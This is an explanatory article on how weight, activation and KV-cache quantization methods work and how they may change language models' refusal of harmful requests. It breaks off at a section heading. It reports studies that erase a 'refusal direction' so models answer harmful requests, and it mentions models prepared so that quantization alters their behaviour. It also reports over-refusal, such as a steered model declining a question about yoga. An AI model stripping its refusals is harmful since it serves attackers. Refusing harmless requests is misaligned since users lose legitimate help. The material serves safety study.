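# How GPTQ, AWQ, bitsandbytes, GGUF, activation quantization and KV-cache quantization differ in their effects on language model safety

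## What quantization rounds and how lost refusals are counted

Quantization stores or computes a language model's numbers in fewer bits than the 16 in which developers usually release them. Each high-precision number gives way to one from a small set of allowed values. The main reason to do this is memory. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with about eight billion parameters, takes up 14.96 GiB at 16 bits and 4.58 GiB in a popular format of between 4 and 5 bits, according to the documentation of llama.cpp's *quantize* tool. (llama.cpp is a program for running models on personal computers.)

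Every rounded number is slightly wrong, and the errors carry into everything the model computes afterwards. Engineers usually check for damage with tests of general ability, and often find very little at 4 bits and above. Those tests don't measure whether the model still refuses the harmful requests it was trained to refuse, and quantization methods differ in how they affect those refusals. An attacker can also prepare a model so that quantization changes its behaviour, but the subject here is models that were not prepared this way.

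### Weights, activations and the key-value cache

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds a vector, often several thousand numbers long, for each one. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write one layer as two additions to the vector x:

x̃ = x + Attn(x), then x′ = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

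Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP, a small neural network, then works on each token separately. Both steps multiply vectors by large matrices of weights, the fixed numbers the model learned in training. Activations are the numbers the model computes from a particular text, including x and the inputs and results of each multiplication.

The key-value cache holds activations from the model's attention layers. Attention turns each token into a query, a key and a value. It compares the newest query with the keys of the tokens so far and uses the match scores to take a weighted average of their values, softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where d is the length of the vectors. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change, so the runtime (the software that runs the model) keeps them in memory. With long texts, the cache dominates memory use (Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, 2026, *Alignment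 Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*). An error in a cached key or value can affect every later token that attends to it.

The methods in common use round different parts of this machinery:

| Method | Weights | Other activations | Key-value cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTQ, AWQ | rounded | 16 bits | 16 bits |
| GGUF formats (llama.cpp) | rounded | 16 bits | 16 bits unless the user chooses otherwise |
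| bitsandbytes, 4-bit | rounded | 16 bits | 16 bits |
| bitsandbytes, 8-bit | rounded | rounded, except outliers | 16 bits |
| SmoothQuant | rounded | rounded | 16 bits unless the user chooses otherwise |
| KIVI, 8-bit floating-point caches | 16 bits | 16 bits | rounded |

The first three rows are weight-only quantization. Qwen's *llama.cpp* page describes all of that program's formats this way, with the file holding low-bit weights that the runtime converts back before computing with them. Papers often abbreviate the bit widths, so W4A16 means 4-bit weights with 16-bit activations. An operator can also combine methods, such as by serving a GPTQ model with a compressed KV cache.

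The methods also differ in when they round. A developer rounds weights once, before anyone uses the model, and can spend hours choosing good values. The resulting errors are the same for every prompt. A runtime has to round activations and cache entries while the user waits, and those errors depend on the prompt.

### Scales, outliers and the real number of bits

The usual scheme is uniform quantization, which spaces the allowed values evenly. With b bits there are 2ᵇ codes. In the form that Xu and colleagues and *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) both give, the quantizer first finds the smallest and largest values it has to cover, then sets a scale s and a zero point z:

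s = (x_max − x_min) / (2ᵇ − 1)

z = round(−x_min / s)

It stores each number x as an integer q, and the model later computes with the reconstruction x̂:

q = clip(round(x / s) + z, 0, 2ᵇ − 1)

x̂ = s(q − z)

The scale is the distance between neighbouring allowed values. The zero point is the code that represents 0, and "clip" moves any code outside the allowed range to the nearest end of that range. A symmetric variant drops the zero point and centres the allowed values on 0.

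Suppose the values in a tensor (a block of numbers such as a matrix) run from −4 to 6, a range of 10. Four bits give 16 codes with 15 steps between them, so the step size, called the scale, is 10/15, or about 0.67. The zero point, the code that represents 0, is 6. Dividing 0.9 by the scale gives 1.35, which rounds to 1, so the stored code is 7, which decodes to 0.67. Rounding changes any value in the range by at most half a step, about 0.33. Eight bits would give 255 steps of about 0.04.

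An error of 0.33 matters little to a value of 5. But if one channel of the tensor, meaning one dimension of its vectors, only runs from −0.5 to 0.5, its whole range spans just 1.5 steps. Values between −0.33 and 0.33 round to 0 and the rest round to 0.67 or −0.67, so most of the differences between values are lost. The steps are this large because the scale also has to cover another channel with a wide range.

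Language models have this problem badly, because a small fraction of their channels have much wider ranges than the others. These are outlier channels. The standard remedy is to use more scales:

- A per-tensor scale covers the whole block, as in the example.
- A per-token scale covers one token's vector. This helps when some tokens have larger values than others, but an outlier channel is part of every token's vector and stretches each of those scales in turn.
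- A per-channel scale covers one channel. The narrow channel above would get steps of 0.067, ten times finer.
- A group scale covers a short run of neighbouring numbers, typically 32 to 128 of them according to *BitLLM* (2026), a study of models on mobile phones.

For weights, "per-channel" usually means one scale for each output row of the matrix, while for activations it means one scale for each column, which holds the values of one dimension across all tokens. *A Survey of Low-bit Large Language Models* (2024) notes that engineers commonly pair per-token scales for activations with per-channel scales for weights.

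Scales take up memory, so *Transforms for LLM Quantization* points out that several numbers must share each one, and an outlier therefore always reduces the precision of the other numbers in its group. Nominal bit-widths also leave out the memory used by scales. For b-bit weights in groups of g with one 16-bit scale per group, *SchurQuant* (2026) puts the effective bits per weight at roughly b + 16/g. Groups of 128 add 0.125 bits per weight, and groups of 32 add 0.5.

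The gap is wider in llama.cpp's formats, some of which also keep selected tensors at higher precision. For Llama 3.1 8B, llama.cpp lists 3.16 effective bits for Q2_K, 3.64 for Q3_K_S, 4.89 for Q4_K_M and 8.50 for Q8_0. A "4-bit" GPTQ model with groups of 128 uses about 4.13 bits per quantized weight, so Q4_K_M uses almost a fifth more. Comparing the two as equals at 4 bits therefore gives the GGUF file an advantage that is unrelated to how well its algorithm rounds.

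### Refusal as a trained behaviour

A model trained only to predict text will continue a harmful request as readily as any other. Developers add refusal afterwards by fine-tuning the model on human ratings or on pairs of better and worse answers. They also wrap each user message in a chat template, which is fixed markup that identifies the text as part of a conversation. Refusal is stored in the same weights as the model's other behavior, and the rounding formulas don't give it special protection.

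Arditi and colleagues looked for where refusal shows up in the activations of 13 open chat models, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. At each layer, and at each template token after the instruction, they averaged the activations for each set and subtracted one average from the other to get a candidate vector. The refusal direction is the candidate that best controlled refusal on separate validation prompts.

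The researchers tested it in two ways. They first erased the direction by replacing every activation x with x′ = x − r̂(r̂ᵀx), where r̂ is the direction scaled to length 1. Models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests refused far fewer afterward and produced unsafe answers. The researchers then added the direction to the activations for harmless requests, and the models began refusing those. Google's Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

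A behaviour that depends on one direction among thousands could fail because of rounding errors that change little else. This is a hypothesis, since Arditi and colleagues did not study quantized models. Later work has also complicated the single-direction account. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reviews findings that whole families of directions can control refusal, and that a model may still represent a request as harmful when a jailbreak has suppressed the refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found them geometrically distinct, yet steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. These findings support the low-dimensional account in part, but they also mean that preserving one measured direction in a quantized model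 does not guarantee that everything refusal depends on is preserved.

### Counting what changed

Perplexity is the most common check on a quantized model. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model assigns to the actual tokens of a text. A perplexity of 5 means that the model gave the right next token a probability of one in five, on (geometric) average, so lower is better. The documentation of llama.cpp's *Perplexity* tool warns against comparing different models, especially when they split text into tokens differently, and notes that fine-tuning typically raises perplexity even when people prefer the results. Perplexity is more useful for comparing a quantized model with the same model at 16 bits, its full-precision baseline.

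Quantization can change individual answers while leaving average accuracy nearly the same. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compared six quantization schemes with 16-bit baselines on seven ability tests. Accuracy changed by no more than 2%, but up to 13.6% of answers switched from right to wrong or from wrong to right. They call these switches flips.

Refusals can flip too. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines, and Xu and colleagues measured it for Mistral-7B on AdvBench, a set of 520 such requests. It was 63.1% at 16 bits and 63.5% with the key-value cache at 3 bits. Judged by those two figures, compression did nothing. The answers to individual requests, reconstructed as counts from the published percentages, look different:

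| | 3-bit cache: refuses | 3-bit cache: answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit baseline: refuses | 272 | 56 | 328 |
| 16-bit baseline: answers | 58 | 134 | 192 |
| Total | 330 | 190 | 520 |

The conditional flip rate, calculated from the top row, is the share of requests refused by the baseline that the quantized model answers, here 56 of 328, or 17.1%. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) instead reports the change in refusal rate in percentage points. By that measure, the same model would show a gain of about 0.4 points.

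Both numbers are correct. The compressed Mistral-7B answered about as many harmful requests as before, so the 17.1% is not a net rise in harmful output. But because of the flips, a developer who had confirmed that the 16-bit model refused a particular request could no longer rely on that result. Measuring flips also requires a control, since some answers can change without compression. The experiments in *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), on a small decision model, include reruns of the uncompressed model with other batch sizes to count these changes. Random sampling can also change a model's answer between runs, which Xu and colleagues avoided by always taking the most probable next token.

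Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that a model answers under stated prompts and sampling settings, and it can change greatly with those conditions. Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction from the weights of Llama 2 7B and tried 159 harmful requests. The attack succeeded on 22.6% of them with the model's default system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) and on 79.9% without it. Attack success rates from studies with different prompts are therefore a poor basis for ranking quantization methods.

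A person or program also has to decide which answers count as refusals. The simplest method is to search for phrases such as "I'm sorry", which detects stock refusals but cannot tell whether the rest of the answer is harmful or coherent. Other studies have a second model judge the answers. Xu and colleagues used the classifier WildGuard, which agreed with human labels on 94% of 200 sampled answers. That is accurate enough to detect a large drop in refusals, but a difference of one or two percentage points between methods could come from labelling errors.

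A higher refusal rate is not always an improvement. Over-refusal means declining harmless requests, and researchers often measure it with XSTest, whose 250 safe prompts superficially resemble dangerous ones. With a 3-bit cache, Mistral-Small-24B went from refusing 63.4% to refusing 78.1% of the harmful requests in another collection, HarmBench. On the safe XSTest prompts its refusals rose as well, from 12.0% to 22.4%, so at least part of the apparent gain in safety was a general tendency to say no. (Kadadekar uses "over-refusal" more narrowly, for a refusal rate that rises by at least 5 points while output quality falls by at least 5.)

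Garbled text causes a different kind of error. Under a 4-bit cache, Qwen-2.5-7B appeared to refuse 97.2% of the safe XSTest prompts, but its perplexity had risen from 6.52 to 44,985, so it probably wasn't refusing in any meaningful sense. Under the rubric that Xu and colleagues gave their human annotators, nonsense counts as refusal. In a search for stock phrases, the same nonsense would count as compliance unless it happened to contain an apology. An unreadable answer helps neither an attacker nor an honest user, so it is neither harmful nor safe, and a study with only two labels will miscount it under either one.

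## How GPTQ, AWQ, bitsandbytes and GGUF choose the rounded weights

The simplest way to quantize a weight matrix is round-to-nearest, which moves every weight to the nearest allowed value and needs only the weights. It works well enough at 8 bits. At 4 bits the damage varies from model to model, and at 3 bits the model can become unusable. *GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) reports results for round-to-nearest on OPT-175B, the largest of a family of open models from Meta. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 8.34 to 10.54 at 4 bits, worse than the 10.13 of an uncompressed OPT model with 13 billion parameters. At 3 bits it rose to about 7,300.

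The methods below either choose the allowed values more carefully or use information about which errors matter most. Some measure error in the weights, and others measure error in a layer's outputs on sample text. None of them measures refusal, so any refusal behavior that survives quantization is a by-product of keeping the weights or layer outputs close to the originals.

### GPTQ

GPTQ handles one weight matrix W at a time. It needs calibration data, which is sample text that the developer runs through the model to see what inputs each matrix receives. Frantar and colleagues used 128 random passages of 2,048 tokens from C4, a collection of crawled web pages. If X holds the inputs that reach the matrix as the model reads this text, GPTQ looks for a matrix of allowed values Ŵ that makes the following as small as possible:

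‖WX − ŴX‖²

The objective is the sum of the squared differences between the layer's outputs before and after rounding. An error in a weight counts only to the extent that it changes those outputs. If two errors cancel out on the calibration text, they add almost nothing to the objective, however far the individual weights have moved.

Each row of W produces one output number, so rounding each row is a separate problem. The squared error for a row is a quadratic function of the changes to its weights, and the Hessian, H = 2XXᵀ, describes the curvature of that function. The diagonal of H measures how large each input tends to be on the calibration text, and the other entries measure how strongly pairs of inputs rise and fall together. H doesn't depend on the weights, so all the rows share it.

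The algorithm then works through the matrix column by column:

1. It rounds the weights in the current column q to the nearest allowed values.
2. It computes the change to the remaining weights in each row that best offsets the new error: δ = −(w_q − quant(w_q)) / [H⁻¹]_qq · (H⁻¹)_:,q. Here quant(w_q) is the rounded weight and (H⁻¹)_:,q is column q of the inverse Hessian.
3. It adds that change to the weights it has not yet rounded and moves on to the next column.

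A row with only two weights, w₁ and w₂, shows what the update does. Suppose their inputs average zero, each have a variance of 1, and have a correlation of 0.8. Apart from a constant factor that cancels in the formula, H has 1 on the diagonal and 0.8 elsewhere, and its inverse has 1 on the diagonal and −0.8 elsewhere. If rounding raises w₁ by 0.4, the update lowers w₂ by 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. The errors in the row's output are then as follows (ignoring the further error from rounding w₂ itself, which no later weight can offset):

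| Input | Output error without the update | Output error with the update |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.4 | 0.4 − 0.32 = 0.08 |
| (1, −1) | 0.4 | 0.4 + 0.32 = 0.72 |
| Mean squared error over all inputs | 0.16 | 0.058 |

The update cuts the mean squared error by almost two thirds. The two inputs usually have the same sign, so the gain on inputs like (1, 1) outweighs the loss on inputs like (1, −1), where the error nearly doubles. The error could also rise on rare prompts if they produce combinations of inputs that the calibration text seldom contains, and this would barely change an average over ordinary text. The example illustrates a possible mechanism and is not evidence that harmful prompts produce such inputs.

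An earlier method, Optimal Brain Quantization, also offsets rounding errors, but it always picks the weight that adds the least error to round next. Each row therefore has its own order and its own sequence of inverse Hessians, which makes the method too slow for models with billions of parameters. Frantar and colleagues found that a fixed order did almost as well on large layers, so GPTQ rounds all rows in the same order and computes the inverse information once. It also adds 1% of the average diagonal value of H to each diagonal entry, and reorganises the calculation around a Cholesky decomposition, a standard matrix factorisation. Without these steps, accumulated numerical errors could push the remaining weights in the wrong direction. After quantizing one block of layers, GPTQ runs the calibration text through the rounded version, so that it fits the next block to inputs close to those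 it will receive.

With these changes, quantizing OPT-175B took about four hours on one GPU. The model's perplexity was 8.34 at 16 bits, 8.37 at 4 bits and 8.68 at 3 bits. The paper's ethics statement says that the tests covered accuracy measures such as perplexity, and calls for a thorough study of secondary effects such as bias.

GPTQ doesn't generally find the best possible Ŵ. Finding it would mean solving the closest vector problem for each row. Multiplying every possible vector of integers by X gives a lattice, a regular but skewed grid of points, and the problem is to find the point closest to the row's original output. *The Geometry of LLM Quantization* (2025) and *The Lattice Geometry of Neural Network Quantization* (2025) both show that GPTQ is equivalent to an approximate method for this problem that László Babai published in 1986, provided that one of the two methods takes the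 coordinates in reverse order. Babai's method fixes one coordinate at a time and never goes back to change it.

The order of the columns can therefore affect the result, sometimes greatly. In *AWQ*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023) quantized the original LLaMA-7B to 3 bits. Perplexity was 5.68 at 16 bits, 7.01 with round-to-nearest, 8.81 with ordinary GPTQ and 6.53 with GPTQ after reordering. Two GPTQ builds can thus differ more from each other in perplexity than either does from round-to-nearest, so a safety result for GPTQ is hard to interpret without knowing the settings.

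The choice of calibration text is another such setting. *Calibrating Beyond English* (2026) compared 4-bit versions of Llama 3.1 8B by their perplexity in several languages:

| Version | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 7.33 | 6.51 |
| 4-bit uniform rounding, no calibration | 8.33 | 7.84 |
| 4-bit GPTQ, English calibration | 8.30 | 8.73 |
| 4-bit GPTQ, Swahili calibration | 9.29 | 9.63 |
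| 4-bit GPTQ, Xhosa calibration | 8.61 | 7.84 |

Calibrating on English barely improved perplexity in English and made it worse in Swahili than plain rounding did. This fits the two-weight example, but the Swahili row doesn't, because calibrating on Swahili gave the worst Swahili perplexity of all, while calibrating on Xhosa, a related language, gave a much better one. The paper attributes GPTQ's better results to calibration text that is diverse and rich in outliers. So results depend on more than how closely the calibration data resembles the text that matters, and adding a few harmful requests to the calibration data may not protect refusals.

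### AWQ

AWQ, short for activation-aware weight quantization, also uses calibration text but takes much less from it. Its starting point is an experiment on which weights matter. Lin and colleagues quantized OPT-6.7B to 3 bits in groups of 128 weights, but left 1% of the weight channels at 16 bits. (A channel here is the column of weights that multiplies one input number.) They chose that 1% in three different ways:

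| 3-bit OPT-6.7B | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| All channels rounded | 23.54 |
| 1% kept at 16 bits, chosen at random | 24.23 |
| 1% kept at 16 bits, chosen for large weights | 22.37 |
| 1% kept at 16 bits, chosen for large activations | 11.39 |
| Full 16-bit model | 10.86 |

Protecting the channels that receive large activations removed nearly all of the damage, because the layer multiplies each weight's error by the activation it receives. Choosing channels by the size of their weights instead barely helped.

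Mixing 16-bit and 3-bit weights in one matrix is awkward for hardware, so AWQ protects the important channels by scaling them. It multiplies a channel's weights by a factor s greater than 1 and divides the incoming activation by the same factor. Without rounding, the product would stay exactly the same. With rounding, it becomes

Q(w·s) · (x/s)

where Q rounds to the nearest allowed value. The step size for a group of weights is Δ = max|w| / 2ᴺ⁻¹ at N bits, and the average rounding error is about a quarter of a step regardless of the weight's size. The scaled weight therefore has about the same rounding error as before, but the activation that multiplies this error is s times smaller. If Δ′ is the step size after scaling, the output error changes by a factor of (Δ′/Δ) · (1/s).

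For example, suppose the largest weight in a 4-bit group is 0.8, so the step is 0.1 and the average rounding error is 0.025. A channel with an activation of 10 then contributes an average output error of 0.25. Doubling its weights leaves the step at 0.1 if none of them exceeds 0.8, and halving the activation to 5 reduces the error to 0.125. A channel with an activation of 0.1 contributes an error of only 0.0025, so protecting it would help little.

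If the factor is large enough to push a scaled weight above the group's old maximum, the quantization step grows and the other weights in the group lose precision. On 3-bit OPT-6.7B, doubling the weights in the most important 1% of channels changed the step in 8.2% of cases and reduced perplexity from 23.54 to 11.92. Multiplying them by four reduced the error on those channels further, but it changed 21.2% of the steps, and perplexity rose to 12.36.

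AWQ therefore searches for a compromise. It computes s_X, the average magnitude of the activations in each channel over the calibration text, and sets the scaling factors to

s = s_Xᵅ

Nothing is scaled at α = 0, and the factors are proportional to the average activations at α = 1. At α = 0.5, a channel with an average activation of 16 gets a factor of 4, and a channel with an average of 1 gets a factor of 1. The program tries 20 values of α between 0 and 1 for each layer and keeps the one that changes the layer's output least on the calibration text. It also clips the range of the weights where that reduces the error, then rounds each weight to the nearest allowed value. It can usually build the division by s into the preceding operation, so the model needs no extra step when it runs.

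Unlike GPTQ, AWQ doesn't adjust some weights to compensate for rounding errors in others, so it has less room to overfit the calibration text. Lin and colleagues tested this with medical abstracts from PubMed and corporate emails from Enron. They calibrated 3-bit OPT-6.7B on each in turn and measured perplexity on both. Calibrating on the other kind of text raised GPTQ's perplexity by 2.3 on the abstracts and 4.9 on the emails, compared with 0.6 and 0.5 for AWQ. AWQ also reached a lower perplexity with 16 calibration sequences than GPTQ did with 192.

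The AWQ developers' programming test gave a similar result. CodeLlama-7B, a version of Llama 2 for writing code, solved 38.5% of a set of Python problems on the first attempt at 16 bits. With 4-bit weights, it solved 37.5% using round-to-nearest, 32.0% using GPTQ and 40.6% using AWQ. The developers were comparing their own method with a competitor, and their calibration experiment used an old model at only 3 bits. Still, GPTQ's loss relative to round-to-nearest is what one would expect if its updates had fitted the calibration text too closely. Perplexity on Wikipedia text showed no such loss in the related Llama 2 7B, where it was 5.47 at 16 bits, 5.73 with round-to-nearest, 5.69 with GPTQ and 5.60 with AWQ.

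AWQ gives little protection to a channel whose average activation is small on ordinary web text, even if that channel becomes very active on certain requests. If refusal relied on such channels, AWQ would round them as coarsely as unimportant ones. Lin and colleagues tested language modelling, coding, mathematics and image description, but not refusal, so their results don't show whether this happens.

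The two methods are also compatible. At 2 bits, applying AWQ's scaling before GPTQ brought the perplexity of OPT-2.7B down from 28.15 to 25.70.

### bitsandbytes at 4 bits

The software library bitsandbytes takes a different approach, since it can convert a model as it loads, without any sample text. Its best-known 4-bit format is NF4, or 4-bit NormalFloat, which Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023), in *QLoRA*, designed around the typical distribution of weights. Trained weights mostly follow a bell curve centred on zero. Evenly spaced values would waste codes on the sparsely populated ends of that curve, so NF4 places its values closer together near zero, where most of the weights are. The 16 levels, to three decimal places, are:

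−1, −0.696, −0.525, −0.395, −0.284, −0.185, −0.091, 0, 0.080, 0.161, 0.246, 0.338, 0.441, 0.563, 0.723, 1

They come from the quantiles of a normal distribution, the points that divide it into equally probable parts. For a k-bit format, the basic formula is

q_i = ½ [Q(i / (2ᵏ + 1)) + Q((i + 1) / (2ᵏ + 1))]

where Q is the quantile function. Each level should then serve about the same number of weights. A symmetric set of 16 levels would have no exact zero, so the designers computed the negative and positive halves separately and joined them at 0. This is why there are seven negative levels and eight positive ones.

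To quantize a matrix, the library divides it into blocks of 64 weights and stores the largest absolute value in each block as that block's constant. It then divides every weight by the constant and rounds the result to the nearest of the 16 levels. Suppose the constant is 0.05. A weight of 0.012 becomes 0.24, which rounds to 0.246 and decodes to 0.0123, an error of 0.0003. A weight of −0.042 becomes −0.84, which rounds to −0.696 and decodes to −0.0348, an error of 0.0072, more than twenty times larger. NF4 therefore stores the many small weights more precisely than the fewer large ones. The exception is the largest weight in each block, which it stores exactly apart from any rounding of the constant.

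Storing one 32-bit constant for every 64 weights adds 0.5 bits per weight. Double quantization reduces this overhead by quantizing the constants to 8 bits, in blocks of 256, with one 32-bit constant for each block. The overhead falls to 8/64 + 32/(64 × 256), or about 0.127 bits per weight. A "4-bit" NF4 model therefore uses 4.5 bits per rounded weight without double quantization and about 4.13 with it.

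NF4 uses no calibration text, so it can't overfit to one. It also has no information about which errors affect the model's output, so it treats weights multiplied by very large activations the same as those multiplied by activations near zero, and it does nothing to offset the errors. Its assumption that weights are normally distributed holds fairly well. When Dettmers and colleagues tested the units of LLaMA 7B for normality at the 5% significance level, 7.5% failed, slightly more than the 5% expected by chance.

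Studies of NF4 sometimes concern QLoRA instead, which is a way of training a model and not merely of loading it. QLoRA stores the original weights W in NF4 and freezes them, then adds two small 16-bit matrices, L₁ and L₂, to each layer. The layer computes

Y = XW + sXL₁L₂

where s is a fixed multiplier, and training changes only L₁ and L₂. The memory saving was the point, as it let the researchers fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model on a single 48 GB GPU. But the result has learned from new data. If a model refuses less after QLoRA, the cause could be the training examples, the rounding or both, and comparing it with the original 16-bit model can't separate them. A fair test of NF4 loads an already finished chat model and leaves it untrained.

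### bitsandbytes at 8 bits

bitsandbytes' 8-bit method, LLM.int8(), rounds activations as well as weights. Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) developed it because outlier channels made ordinary 8-bit arithmetic fail on larger models. *LLM.int8()* reports up to 150,000 outlying values per 2,048-token sequence in a model with 13 billion parameters, all of them in at most seven dimensions. Setting those dimensions to zero raised perplexity by 600 to 1,000%, whereas removing the same number of random dimensions raised it by about 0.1%.

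LLM.int8() splits each matrix multiplication in two. It looks through the incoming activations for any dimension that contains a value with a magnitude above 6, and it multiplies those dimensions by their weights at 16 bits. For the remaining dimensions, which make up about 99.9% of the total, it rounds both activations and weights to integers between −127 and 127, with one scale per token for the activations and one per output column for the weights. It then multiplies the integers, converts the result back and adds the two parts:

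XW ≈ Σ_{h in O} X_h W_h (16 bits) + S · Σ_{h not in O} X_h W_h (8 bits)

O is the set of outlier dimensions, and S undoes the scaling. On the 13-billion-parameter model, perplexity was 12.45 at baseline, 16.48 with 8-bit arithmetic but no split, and 12.45 with the same arithmetic and the split.

In LLM.int8(), the set O and the activation scales depend on the prompt, so the method as a whole has no fixed set of rounding errors, unlike NF4. It is still a mild form of activation quantization because it uses 8 bits and does not round the outliers, which are the hardest values to round. Methods such as SmoothQuant, which also round the outliers, alter a model more.

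### GGUF and the k-quants

GGUF is a file format that *llama.cpp* and programs built on it use to store a model's weights. According to *Privacy-Preserving Real-Time Vietnamese-English Translation on iOS using Edge AI* (2025), a single model may be available as GGUF files with several quantization levels. A claim that GGUF preserves or damages refusal is therefore incomplete unless it names the quantization scheme used in the file.

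GGUF has three main families of quantization schemes. The oldest, such as Q4_0 and Q8_0, divide the weights into small blocks and round them using a scale and, in some versions, an offset. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (2026) lists these as the standard or legacy formats. The k-quants, such as Q4_K, have a more elaborate structure and search for good scales. In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) describe the k-quants as the most widely used family and give, to their knowledge, the first formal description of the algorithm outside its source code. The i-quants use calibration text to reduce the error in the model's activations.

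The k-quants group weights into super-blocks of 256. At 4 and 5 bits, a super-block contains 8 blocks of 32 weights, and at 2, 3 and 6 bits it contains 16 blocks of 16. A 4-bit block has its own scale and minimum, and the program reconstructs each weight x_i from its code Q_i as Q_i · scale + min. To choose these numbers, it tries to minimise

Σ w_i (x_i − (Q_i · scale + min))²

where w_i is the importance of each weight. Without calibration text, the program estimates importance from the weights alone. Q2_K, for example, uses the square of the weight, so that large weights count for more.

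For each block, the search goes as follows:

1. The program starts with the scale and minimum that just cover the range of the block.
2. It changes the scale slightly and rounds the weights again to get new codes.
3. Keeping those codes fixed, it uses weighted linear regression to find the scale and minimum that reconstruct the weights best.
4. It repeats this with other small changes and keeps improvements.

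Then it quantizes the scales and minimums of the whole super-block and rounds the weights a last time with those quantized values.

A small example shows why the search helps. Take four equally important weights, 0, 1, 2 and 3.6, and the four codes that 2 bits allow. Covering the full range needs a scale of 1.2 and gives reconstructed values of 0, 1.2, 2.4 and 3.6, with a total squared error of 0.20. Regression on the same codes gives a scale of 1.18 and a minimum of −0.12. The reconstructed values become −0.12, 1.06, 2.24 and 3.42, so the extremes are no longer exact, but the total squared error falls to about 0.11.

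The k-quants adjust the allowed values to suit each block, whereas GPTQ takes the allowed values as given and adjusts the weights it has not yet rounded. In their basic form, the k-quants also keep the rounded weights close to the originals without using data about the inputs, so they don't favour common prompts over rare ones.

A Q4_K super-block uses 144 bytes to store 256 weights, or 4.5 bits per weight. According to Modular's documentation page *block_Q4_K*, it contains 128 bytes of 4-bit codes, 12 bytes of 6-bit scales and minimums, and two 16-bit numbers that apply to the whole super-block.

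The final letter in a name such as Q4_K_M is S, M or L, and Egashira and colleagues explain that these stand for increasing shares of layers kept at higher precision. Q4_K_M therefore mixes types, which is why it averages 4.89 bits per weight on Llama 3.1 8B although the basic 4-bit type uses 4.5. Debian's *llama-quantize*, a 2026 copy of the conversion program's manual, lists options that let users choose the type of each tensor and leave the output layer unrounded. It also warns that quantizing an already quantized model can severely reduce quality, a risk for anyone who builds a small file from another quantized GGUF file instead of the original weights.

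### The importance matrix

Some GGUF models are calibrated, although people often describe them all as uncalibrated, in contrast with GPTQ and AWQ. llama.cpp's quantization program can use importance figures from a file called an importance matrix, or imatrix, which a separate llama.cpp tool computes from a text the user chooses. The imatrix is optional, but the documentation in Debian's package marks it "highly recommended". Qwen also notes that users can import scales computed by AWQ, so the two methods can be combined in one GGUF file.

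With an importance matrix, the k-quant search prioritizes weights that matter on the sample text. It doesn't adjust later weights to offset earlier errors as GPTQ does, so its use of the data is closer to AWQ's. The effect on quality depends on the bit-width. *qwen3 4b lowram bench*, a self-published test of the model Qwen3-4B, computed the matrix from the Wikipedia collection wikitext-2. At Q4_K_M, quantization raised perplexity by 0.30 without the matrix and 0.25 with it. At Q3_K_M, the rises were 2.23 and 1.39. This is one informal test of one small model, but the larger gain at 3 bits is plausible because there is more error to redistribute.

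In that test, the files made with and without the importance matrix were the same size, 2.50 GB at Q4_K_M and 2.08 GB at Q3_K_M. Two files with the same scheme name and size can therefore contain different weights. If a refusal study reports only "Q4_K_M", readers can't tell whether the builder used a matrix or what text went into it.

The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), on a Polish language model, describes GGUF versions calibrated on a purpose-built collection of Polish and English text. Borgersen and Goodwin (2025) report in *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance* that most of the importance matrices behind models available online come mainly from English text. They quantized Llama 3.3 70B with matrices from English, Norwegian and Malayalam text, tested the results in English and Norwegian, and found no statistically significant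 differences. This suggests that k-quants may be less sensitive to the calibration language than GPTQ was in *Calibrating Beyond English*, but the two studies used different tests and models of very different sizes, and a non-significant result can't rule out a small effect. Neither study measured refusals.

### What "4-bit" buys

The methods differ in almost everything that could plausibly affect refusal, including effective bits per weight. In the table, a rounded weight is a weight the method stores at low precision.

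| Build | What it rounds | Data used | Error it minimises | Effective bits per rounded weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTQ, 4-bit, groups of 128 | weights | sample text | change in each layer's output, with later weights offsetting earlier errors | about 4.16 |
| AWQ, 4-bit, groups of 128 | weights | sample text, mainly average activation sizes | change in each layer's output, by choice of scaling exponent | about 4.13, or 4.16 with zero points |
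| NF4 | weights | none | no search; levels suit a normal distribution | 4.5, or 4.13 with double quantization |
| LLM.int8() | weights and activations, except outlier dimensions | none in advance | no search; outliers stay at 16 bits | slightly over 8 |
| Q4_K | weights | none, or sample text with an importance matrix | weighted error in the weights of each block | 4.5 |
| Q4_K_M | weights, some at higher precision | none, or sample text with an importance matrix | weighted error in the weights of each block | 4.89 on average over Llama 3.1 8B |

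The figure for GPTQ is a little above the 4.13 that a scale alone would give, because it includes a 4-bit zero point for each group. (Frantar and colleagues put the overhead of groups of 128 at about 0.15 bits.)

Even these numbers don't show which build uses more bits overall, because the methods leave different parts of the model unquantized. In the original GPTQ experiments, the embeddings (the table that turns tokens into vectors) and the output layer (which turns the final vector into token probabilities) stayed at 16 bits. Llama 3.1 8B has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and vectors of 4,096 numbers, so those two parts hold about 1.05 billion of its 8.03 billion weights. A GPTQ build that keeps them at 16 bits and rounds the rest to 4.16 bits averages about 5.7 bits per weight, or about 5.3 GiB in total. The Q4_K_M file is smaller, at 4.58 GiB, because it quantizes those parts as well.

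Q4_K_M therefore produces a smaller file than GPTQ, despite its higher figure in the table. On Llama 3.1 8B, GPTQ would have to use fewer bits somewhere to match that file size, so a comparison at equal size would favour Q4_K_M even more in the layers that do most of the computing.

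## GGUF compared with GPTQ and AWQ on six small models

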